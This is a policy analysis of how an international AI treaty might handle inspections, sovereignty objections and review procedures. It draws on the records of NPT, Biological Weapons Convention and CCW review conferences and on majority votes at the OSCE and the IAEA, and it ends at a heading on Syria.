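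These protections slow inspections but don't prevent them. Two other provisions go beyond what the Constitution clearly requires. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples collected in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. The ban on exporting samples began as one of 28 conditions that the Senate attached when it approved the convention in 1997.

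The convention lets inspectors send samples to laboratories abroad, so that other parties don't have to trust the inspected state's chemists. Under the American rule, laboratories in the United States would have to analyse any American sample. If every party claimed the same exception, a state that was cheating would benefit most. The president's right of refusal is potentially worse, because it lets a suspected government decide whether to allow an inspection. Since challenge inspections have gone unused, the harm from this right has so far been mainly the example it sets. The harm from delay is easier to see. Congress passed the Act 18 months after the convention took effect, and inspectors did not enter American commercial plants until 2000, after they had visited plants in other countries.

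An AI treaty could keep the warrants but leave out the right of refusal. It would have to give a judge time to act. The MIRI draft's 24 hours, far less than the chemical convention allows, might be too short if a company refused consent and the government had to show probable cause. The government might also need to reveal another country's intelligence to the judge. A rule like the one on samples would do less harm to AI inspections than to chemical ones, because foreign inspectors could watch a model being tested on American soil and check the result themselves.

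Companies would still have some claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property that the government may have to pay for if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Congress could reduce the risk of having to pay by setting the terms of disclosure before companies submit any training code. Permanent monitors might also give companies a claim. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, though the Court distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections. It is unclear whether a foreign monitor stationed in a private data centre would be more like a union organiser or a safety inspector.

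### Rules written by two powers

States without frontier AI object instead that the countries with the best laboratories may write the rules for everyone else. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary, warns that the US–China dialogue could grow from talks about strategic stability into an effort to set rules for others. According to the commentary, India has consistently held that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. India did not sign the Call for Control and has not joined the AI cooperation organisation that China promotes.

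India has objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats states unequally. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967. China qualified because it tested one in 1964, but India did not test until 1974 and has never joined. In 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this division "nuclear apartheid". An AI treaty could create a similar division if it let countries keep the large models they had already trained but forbade anyone else to train an equivalent.

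Several African governments expressed related fears at the Security Council in 2025. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that it refused to be a testing ground for other countries' AI. The position of Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, favours scrutiny. Because a few countries dominate AI development and regulation, he wanted a global framework to limit the harm that they and private companies could do to everyone else.

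These governments mostly want a share of the technology and a say in how others use it. They object to one-sided scrutiny, and reciprocal rules can address much of that objection. Every party could face the same reporting duties and inspections above a given computing threshold. Inspectors would then spend most of their time in the United States and China, where most of the largest data centres are.

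Countries with equal duties can still have unequal prospects. A cap on training runs has no immediate effect on a country with no large data centres, but it may prevent that country from ever catching up. Negotiators faced a similar problem over the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its main limits, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps them comply. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group.

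An AI treaty could copy the fund and the voting rule more easily than the extra time. If large training runs are dangerous wherever they happen, allowing newcomers another ten years of them would defeat the treaty's purpose. Parties that gave up such runs could receive cheap access to tested models, help with training their own evaluators and real votes in the governing body. The United States prefers to offer access without the votes. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an American plan to spread US AI technology, standards and governance models abroad, and to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

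A limited agreement between the two leading powers might nevertheless reduce the danger sooner than a global one. The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who also wants a multilateral framework, called for US–Chinese talks on AI like the US–Soviet talks of the Cold War. Other countries have much less reason to object if the two powers limit only themselves. Their objection is very strong when an agreement binds countries that had no vote on it, as the MIRI draft's rules on hidden projects would.

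### Can scrutiny become a weapon?

Trump and China's leaders both make versions of the accusation that international scrutiny is selective. In his 2026 speech, Trump complained that the UN Human Rights Council criticised American immigration enforcement while overlooking abuses by repressive regimes, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). The Council's record partly supports critics on several sides. Israel is the only country with its own permanent item on the Council's agenda. In October 2022, the Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report about abuses in China's Xinjiang region.

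China applied its view of sovereignty to AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The Initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. It says AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. It opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI development, a clear reference to American export controls. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

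China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, again lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. It also calls for systems to test and evaluate AI risks, for sharing information about threats, and for joint work on emergency response.

China is therefore more open than the Trump administration to governance through the UN, though neither document proposes letting foreign inspectors into Chinese AI laboratories. The Tribune concludes that Beijing has taken the high ground in its rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". But China accepts routine international inspections of its chemical industry, under rules that apply equally to every party, so its idea of sovereignty allows some inspection.

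Each side would have reason to suspect the other's motives. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese laboratory in the same week that it tightened restrictions on chip sales, China would wonder whether the request was about safety or competition. Routine inspections reduce this problem because no state has to accuse another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons chooses many of the chemical plants it inspects partly at random. An AI body could examine every training run above a threshold and a random selection of smaller ones.

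Random selection can't replace inspections after an incident or a tip from an employee, so the objection about selective scrutiny still partly holds. A treaty could require the same evidence for every request and have independent experts write up the facts before governments discuss them. Governments would still vote according to their alliances, but they would find it harder to misrepresent what had happened. Selective scrutiny may also let powerful states escape examination entirely. A government that complains of unfair treatment while blocking reviews of itself makes this selectivity worse.

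### Could a country recover from a pause?

McBride and Thierer predict that if the United States accepts limits on AI, other countries will use the time to catch up or race ahead, with disastrous long-term effects on American security. A company that stops work may also lose researchers and investors, who might not return when the limits end.

Most scrutiny does not require a state to pause AI development. A government can answer questions while its companies keep training models, and inspectors can visit a data centre while it is running. If a treaty requires approval before a large training run, it can set a deadline for the reviewers and let the run proceed if they miss it. The objection that scrutiny would force a pause therefore applies mainly to agreements that limit development.

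How much a country would lose by stopping depends on its lead and on whether its rivals also stop. Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes about seven months. Suppose both countries agree to stop for 12 months, but China secretly continues at half its normal speed. China would gain six months, which would leave the United States one month ahead on Finke's figure, or a year ahead if its lead had been 18 months. If both countries stopped, the lead would not change. This calculation ignores the possibility that a small advantage at the right moment could be decisive, which is what worries many American officials most.

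The fear of cheating is a better argument for inspection than against it. McBride and Thierer write that countries break their legal commitments when their security is at stake. The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence for this, but the treaty it violated had no inspectors. A government that expects its rival to cheat can reduce the risk by securing access to the rival's data centres for its own or international inspectors. It will have to offer the same access in return, and it can't consistently refuse all inspection at home while demanding certainty about others.

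Reciprocity doesn't help with a country that never joined. For this case, Finke recommends a right to withdraw at four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A party that noticed an outsider's construction in time could then resume development before the outsider overtook it.

Governments will also weigh the danger of a pause against the danger of continuing, and better inspection rules can't settle disagreements about how dangerous AI is. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as an affront to sovereignty, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The Trump administration does not see AI this way. According to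 CSIS, Kratsios told the Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation". Several leaders of American AI companies disagree, and called in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown.

### Which objections apply to a simple question?

Most of the sovereignty objections would lose their force if a treaty only required a state to answer written questions and let it leave out military and trade secrets. Under such a treaty, Australia could ask the United States how officials had supervised OpenAI before the Medicare breach, and the United States would have to answer within ten days. No foreigner would enter a laboratory, and no company would have to stop work. The objections would return if Australia asked for an inspection or a limit on training.

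| Objection | Against a written question | Against inspections or limits | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National control | Weak, since no law has to change | Strong if a treaty body can add new limits | Consent to each new limit |
| Secrets | Weak, since the state can withhold them | Strong for code, weights and military sites | Managed access |
| Private rights | Weak if the government already has the facts | Moderate; courts may require warrants or compensation | Managed access and national law |
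| Unequal treatment | Weak if every party must answer | Strong if two powers hold vetoes | Reciprocity |
| Selective use | Moderate, since rivals choose whom to question | Strong when inspections depend on suspicion | Reciprocity and routine selection |
| A lost lead | Very weak | Strong if rivals can evade a pause | Reciprocity backed by inspection |

Reciprocity gives a government a reason to consent only if it wants to know what the others are doing. A government that is sure of its lead and doubts the danger may think it would get too little in return to justify answering even one letter. Axios (2025) pointed out that if the United States stays outside, it might have no part in any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

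## What have review conferences that decide by consensus achieved?

Review conferences that decide by consensus have made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanent, banned a blinding weapon before armies deployed it widely, and filled some gaps in the treaty on biological weapons. They have done much worse at judging what individual governments do, because any party can block the final document, even the party it criticises. Governments have also carried out only some of the steps they agreed to. In 2026 an NPT conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, and a conference on conventional weapons never held its planned review of how states were applying the treaty.

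### How a conference arrives at a final document

The parties to an arms control treaty usually hold a review conference every five years. The NPT conference lasts about four weeks and follows three preparatory meetings, where the parties settle the agenda and try to agree on recommendations. At the meetings before the 2015 conference, they settled the procedure but produced no recommendations, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments.

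Governments submit national reports on how they have applied the treaty and then open the conference with a general debate. The NPT's parties divide the detailed work among three committees, on disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The chairs turn delegations' proposals into draft paragraphs, and the conference president combines these into one document, which normally assesses the past five years and sets out steps for the next five. Unlike the Universal Periodic Review, the conference doesn't hold a session on each state's record.

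At the end of a review conference, the president asks whether anyone objects to the draft. A single objection stops it, but a government can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) describes how a president can press the remaining opponents by putting a widely supported draft to the conference. They can then stop it only by objecting in public, which few governments want to do.

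If an NPT review conference fails to reach consensus, the parties adopt a procedural report. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy criticised the 2005 report for listing only the participants, officials and documents. The conference's rules allow a vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but the parties have avoided holding one.

### The NPT's eleven conferences

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed on a final declaration at four of their first eight review conferences, according to the United Nations' *2015 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*. They have not agreed on one since 2010. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, also counts 1995 as a success because the parties took important decisions that year, although they could not agree on how well the treaty had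 worked.

| Year | Agreed final document? | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Support for the treaty, with concern about the continuing arms race |
| 1980 | No | Disagreement over nuclear disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | Support for the treaty, with some disputes recorded separately |
| 1990 | No | Disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests |
| 1995 | No agreed review, but a package of decisions | Indefinite extension of the treaty |
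| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disagreement over priorities and the status of earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes, for future action only | Action plan with 64 points |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on weapons in the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | The Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme, among other disputes |

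The 1985 conference reached consensus even though nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) credits this to the United States and the Soviet Union, which put their differences aside to strengthen the treaty. Reaching Critical Will explains that the parties also moved the worst disputes out of the declaration and into another part of the final document. Non-aligned states printed two proposed resolutions there instead of demanding a vote on them, and Iran and Iraq attached rival statements about attacks on nuclear facilities. This allowed every government to accept the declaration without giving up its position.

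### What came of the promises

The NPT's extension in 1995 was the most durable of these results. The parties made the treaty permanent without a vote, rather than extending it for another fixed term, and it remains in force with 191 parties. The decision has lasted partly because it required no further action. But states without nuclear weapons lost some leverage, since they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear-weapon states failed to disarm.

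In return, the nuclear-weapon states accepted disarmament aims in 1995, and the parties made those aims more specific in 2000 and 2010. Governments have carried out some of the aims.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996 (1995) | Governments met the deadline. |
| Bring the test ban into force (2000) | It is still not in force. The United States never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. |
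| Stop test explosions in the meantime (2000) | None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a test since 1996, but the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020. |
| Agree within five years to stop producing nuclear material for weapons (2000) | Governments have not started negotiating the treaty. |
| Preserve the US–Russian treaty limiting missile defences (2000) | The United States left it in 2002. |
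| Bring New START into force and carry it out (2010) | It took effect in 2011 and both sides met its limits. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (2010) | It did not take place that year. |
| Report on disarmament in 2014 (2010) | All five nuclear-weapon states submitted reports. |

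The record was still poor in 2015. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Highlights of the 2015 NPT Review Conference* (2015) calls it regrettable that earlier commitments remained unfulfilled and that nobody had a plan to fix this. Governments mostly kept promises that matched what they already intended to do. For example, the United States and Russia had signed New START a month before the 2010 conference began, so little of the credit for the treaty belongs to the conference.

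Even a broken promise gives other states something to cite. In the 2000 steps, the nuclear-weapon states promised for the first time to eliminate their arsenals completely, and other governments have judged their conduct against that promise ever since. In 2005 the parties argued about whether the earlier promises still counted, which suggests that the promises had become inconvenient.

### How the last three NPT conferences failed

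In 2015 the parties disagreed over the Middle East conference that they had failed to hold. The draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016, whether or not the countries in the region had agreed on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. Their objection mainly protected Israel, which is not a party to the NPT.

Because the conference decided by consensus, Russia alone was able to block the 2022 document after four weeks of negotiations. It objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its own forces had occupied that March.

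The 2026 failure, at a conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was less clear-cut. The president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page draft unusually early and reduced it to eight pages over several revisions. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what delegations removed or weakened along the way, including:

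- the urgency of nuclear disarmament, and criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START
- North Korea's weapons programme
- the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) five safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant
- human control over nuclear weapons, and measures against risks from emerging technologies.

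Arms Control Today reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals. The paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were apparently dropped because Russia objected, to the annoyance of Japan, South Korea and several European governments. Supporters of the test ban managed to keep a request that the nuclear-weapon states ratify it.

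By the last day, most attention was on one paragraph in brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not accepted. The paragraph expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards. Viet concluded that the two positions could not be reconciled and did not put the draft to the conference, saying he wanted to remain neutral. Elbahtimy notes that this also spared both governments the embarrassment of objecting publicly.

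The conference might still have agreed on one reform that would have helped scrutiny. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present their national reports and discuss them with other parties in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the final draft required this only in the next cycle and in a private session, which would probably have excluded campaign groups and international organisations. The United States proposed adopting this section as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected, as did Iran according to Chatham House, and the proposal failed.

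Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that the parties' legal obligations remain. IAEA inspectors don't need a final document to do their work. Elbahtimy thinks this reassurance is misguided because a treaty also depends on governments staying willing to support it politically. His argument is hard to test so soon, but the treaty survived earlier failures, and three of its four final declarations followed conferences that had failed to agree on a review.

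Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. This would make agreement easier, but doubts about whether states are complying often arise in those disputes. If delegates left out Iran, North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, they would review only the cases where the treaty matters least. Leaving them out is therefore reasonable only if another body can deal with them. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which can decide by majority, had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

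### Reports on biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable board and no inspectors, so its review conferences have had to supply some of the missing machinery. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year on four subjects:

- high-security laboratories and other centres doing research relevant to the convention
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- the publication of biological research
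- contacts between scientists from different countries.

Experts designed the forms in 1987. The 1991 review conference extended them to cover national laws, vaccine plants and biodefence programmes, and asked each state to declare any offensive or defensive biological programme it had run since 1946.

Governments made little use of the system. For about thirty years, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report in any given year, and many of those that did kept it from the public. Some sent the same information repeatedly. The commitment was political, so ignoring it broke no treaty, and nobody was assigned to check the reports. The Soviet Union took part while running its secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992 on the new form for past programmes.

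Other review conference decisions have proved useful in disputes. The convention says very little about how parties should consult one another, but the conferences of 1986 and 1991 agreed that any party could call a meeting of all parties to discuss a problem. Cuba used this procedure in 1997 and Russia in 2022. Neither meeting resolved the dispute, but without the procedure the accused governments could have avoided a formal meeting.

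The consensus rule has also disrupted these conferences. On the last day of the 2001 conference, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating a verification protocol, and the conference's president suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from collapsing. In 2022 the parties agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention but could not agree on a review of its individual articles.

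### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its review conferences can therefore produce new binding law as well as political promises.

At the first review conference, in October 1995, the parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. It prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and bars parties from transferring them to anyone. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, and the United States had been developing one. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban, which the United States opposed until weeks before the conference.

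Governments gave up relatively little in this protocol. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide missiles, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, and few soldiers relied on the prohibited kind. The protocol does not provide for inspections, but all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined it, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

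Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, were much harder to agree on because armies already had large stocks. In 2008 a group of states agreed on a complete ban outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. The major military powers then supported a weaker CCW protocol, which would have prohibited munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many others for up to 12 years. About fifty governments rejected this protocol at the 2011 review conference because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable and undermine the complete ban.

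Consensus worked against the major powers in this case, because smaller states could block a text that the owners of the weapons wanted. Under majority voting, the major powers would still have needed enough votes, but not the agreement of every critic.

### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. At the 2021 review conference, most governments wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the parties settled for ten days of further discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiating such rules.

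In 2023 they gave a group of government experts the slightly clearer task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The report left open whether the instrument should be binding.

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled immediately because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The 128 parties therefore could not adopt an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners saw the objection as an attempt to avoid criticism of Russia's alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia said it supported the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland.

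Russia had raised similar objections before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that an annual meeting of the CCW's parties had to proceed informally because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless other parties restricted observers. The parties shortened the next year's meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

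In 2026 the parties again moved much of their work into informal talks. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters. About 100 governments supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Red Cross and several campaign groups wanted one year of negotiations, but the United States wanted five, according to Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць» зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). France and others suggested a mix of binding and non-binding measures. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively resisting a process focused on negotiations.

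The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties wrote "develop" instead, Thoni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

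Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are reasonable. Governments have moved from describing possible elements to drafting an instrument, but opponents of binding rules gave up very little, because any party can object again when the group reports in 2028.

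The parties also failed to review how states were applying the convention and its existing protocols, though discussion of future rules continued. Anews reports that Nakamitsu attributed this failure to the procedural disputes and regretted it, particularly at a time of increasing conflict and civilian casualties.

Few states opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, while 163 states voted in favour. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. In Geneva, where states decide by consensus, that majority could not require the minority to negotiate.

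### How an agreed text can affect a treaty's meaning

Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps explain why governments put so much effort into a few paragraphs of a final document. It requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. A final document can contain such an agreement, which governments don't have to ratify and courts can use years later.

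Only some sentences in a final document have this effect. A promise to hold a conference in 2012, for example, is a plan for action and gives little guidance on how to interpret the treaty. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of parties counts as a later agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" about interpretation. The parties can reach that agreement by consensus, and the document itself doesn't have to be binding. But consensus alone doesn't prove that they agree, because a government may stay silent about wording without sharing the others' view of what it means.

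Article V of the NPT promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for digging canals and releasing gas. In 2000 the parties agreed to read the article in light of the test ban, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. This left Article V with almost no practical effect, though its text did not change. Similarly, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1996 that its first article effectively covers the use of biological weapons, although the article does not list use among the acts it prohibits.

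The International Court of Justice showed the limits of this method in its 2014 ruling on Japan's whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling convention allows governments to permit the killing of whales for scientific research, and Australia argued that Japan's programme was not really scientific. Australia and New Zealand relied partly on International Whaling Commission resolutions that favoured non-lethal research. The Court held that recommendations adopted by consensus or unanimously may help to interpret the convention. But the Commission had adopted many of these resolutions without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so the Court did not treat them as an agreement on what the convention meant. Australia still won by twelve votes to four, mainly because Japan could not show that the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its scientific aims.

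The Whaling judgment gives consensus decisions a practical advantage over majority decisions. Suppose an AI treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) without a containment test. A company in state A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the limit, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. If a review conference has agreed by consensus that further training counts towards the total, A will find it very hard to argue in court that the treaty means something else. If the conference had adopted that reading by majority and A had voted against it, A could rely on the judgment. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would change the treaty, so it would normally require a formal amendment even if the conference agreed to it by consensus.

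The same reasoning applies to the 2010 NPT document. The parties adopted its action plan by consensus, but its review of past conduct is weak evidence of what they agreed, because it carries a note saying that it is the president's responsibility (reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026). The 2026 draft is weaker evidence still, because the parties did not adopt it.

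### Does consensus shield the state under review?

Defenders of consensus can argue that it helps keep powerful states involved. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the NPT, but none has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which other states adopted by vote. Every major military power has joined the blinding-laser protocol, but some have not joined the ban on cluster munitions, which was negotiated in a different forum. A government that knows it can't be outvoted risks less by taking part, and it finds it harder to disown a text it has accepted.

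These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the decision rule. Nuclear-armed states reject the 2017 treaty mainly because it would require them to give up their weapons, and they would probably reject it whatever its decision rule. Consensus also does not guarantee that states will keep their promises. The United States accepted the 2000 promise to preserve the missile defence treaty and left that treaty two years later.

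Critics argue that consensus protects the states that a review is meant to examine. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some governments of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The NPT record partly supports this criticism. Russia blocked a text about its occupation of a power plant in 2022, and Iran refused one about its safeguards breaches in 2026, though American insistence on naming Iran also contributed to that failure. In the failed 2015 review, however, the objecting states were not themselves under review.

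A veto can protect a state long before the last day of a conference. The nuclear-weapon states never had to block criticism of their arsenals in 2026, because the conference president had already removed most of it in the hope of reaching agreement. A count of formal objections would miss this influence. By contrast, the October vote on autonomous weapons showed publicly which five governments were opposed.

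A state that blocks the final document can still face criticism in the debate. European governments criticised Russia in New York, and Iran and its opponents answered one another's accusations at length. But the objecting state prevents others from turning that criticism into a common judgment, which matters most when the facts are disputed and no other body has established them. Other governments could cite the IAEA on Iran, but they had no equivalent source on autonomous weapons, and observers who might have supplied evidence were excluded from many discussions.

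Consensus therefore suits some tasks in an AI treaty much better than others. If the parties met after a breach like the Medicare one, the United States might well accept a common definition of a reportable incident, which would apply to China too. It would be much less likely to accept a finding that American officials had failed to supervise OpenAI.

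## How can a review go ahead when the reviewed state objects?

A review can go ahead over a state's objection if the state agreed in advance to a rule that removes its veto. Some agreements exclude the accused state from the decision or let a majority decide. Others require the parties to accept an expert report unless all of them reject it, or set a fixed date for each state's review so that nobody has to decide to begin it. These rules have produced many findings against unwilling governments but have been much less successful at getting them to admit inspectors.

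### Leaving out the accused state

In January 1992, while Yugoslavia was breaking up, the CSCE (1992) adopted an exception to its consensus rule in the Prague Document. In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments, the other states could act without the consent of the state concerned. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". It allows only political declarations and other political steps outside that state's territory, so the other states cannot use it to send inspectors.

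*The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) describes the first use. On 12 May 1992, senior officials decided that until the end of June they would deal with the war in Bosnia without Yugoslavia's consent. In July the other states barred Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro, from all meetings. They meant the suspension to last until 13 October, according to CVCE, but it continued until November 2000, a month after President Slobodan Milošević lost power.

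The CSCE lost its access to the country because of the suspension. In September 1992 it had sent missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina to collect information on human rights violations and encourage talks. Their mandate expired in June 1993, and Yugoslavia would cooperate further only if it regained equal status with the other participants, according to OSCE's *First CSCE field operations deployed*. In *Resolution 855 (1993)*, the UN Security Council asked Yugoslavia to reconsider, but it did not. Five years later, with fighting under way in Kosovo, Perry found the two sides still arguing over whether the missions should return before or after the suspension ended.

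OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* records no later use of the consensus-minus-one rule. An accused state needs only one ally to block a decision under this rule. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the organisation's chair said that 56 of the 57 states would have to agree to end Russia's participation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE countries don’t have common opinion on issue of further participation*. In *Troubled Waters*, Vogel (2024) expects other states to veto any attempt to exclude Russia or Belarus. The United States and China would probably each have at least one ally in a large AI treaty, so consensus minus one would mainly restrain isolated countries.

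### Majority votes on Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and decides most questions by a majority of votes cast, excluding abstentions. Russia and China have no veto on the Board. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Iran had no seat on the Board that year. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The Board postponed formally reporting the finding to the UN Security Council.

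If the Board's voting rule had required two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the Board's finding from that of the bombing. The effect of the next vote was clearer. In November 2025 the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards fully, which prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on how to resume them at the bombed sites, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

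On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It last did so in 2006, and the Council then ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to take similar action this time because Russia and China opposed the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

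Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said continuing American and Israeli attacks made safe access "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Four Western governments replied in November that the IAEA's director general saw no technical obstacle. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

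The majority rule still let the IAEA reach a judgment that Iran could not suppress. In its November report, the agency concluded that it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Under a consensus rule, Iran's allies could have kept the Board from acting on such a report.

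### Majority votes on Syria

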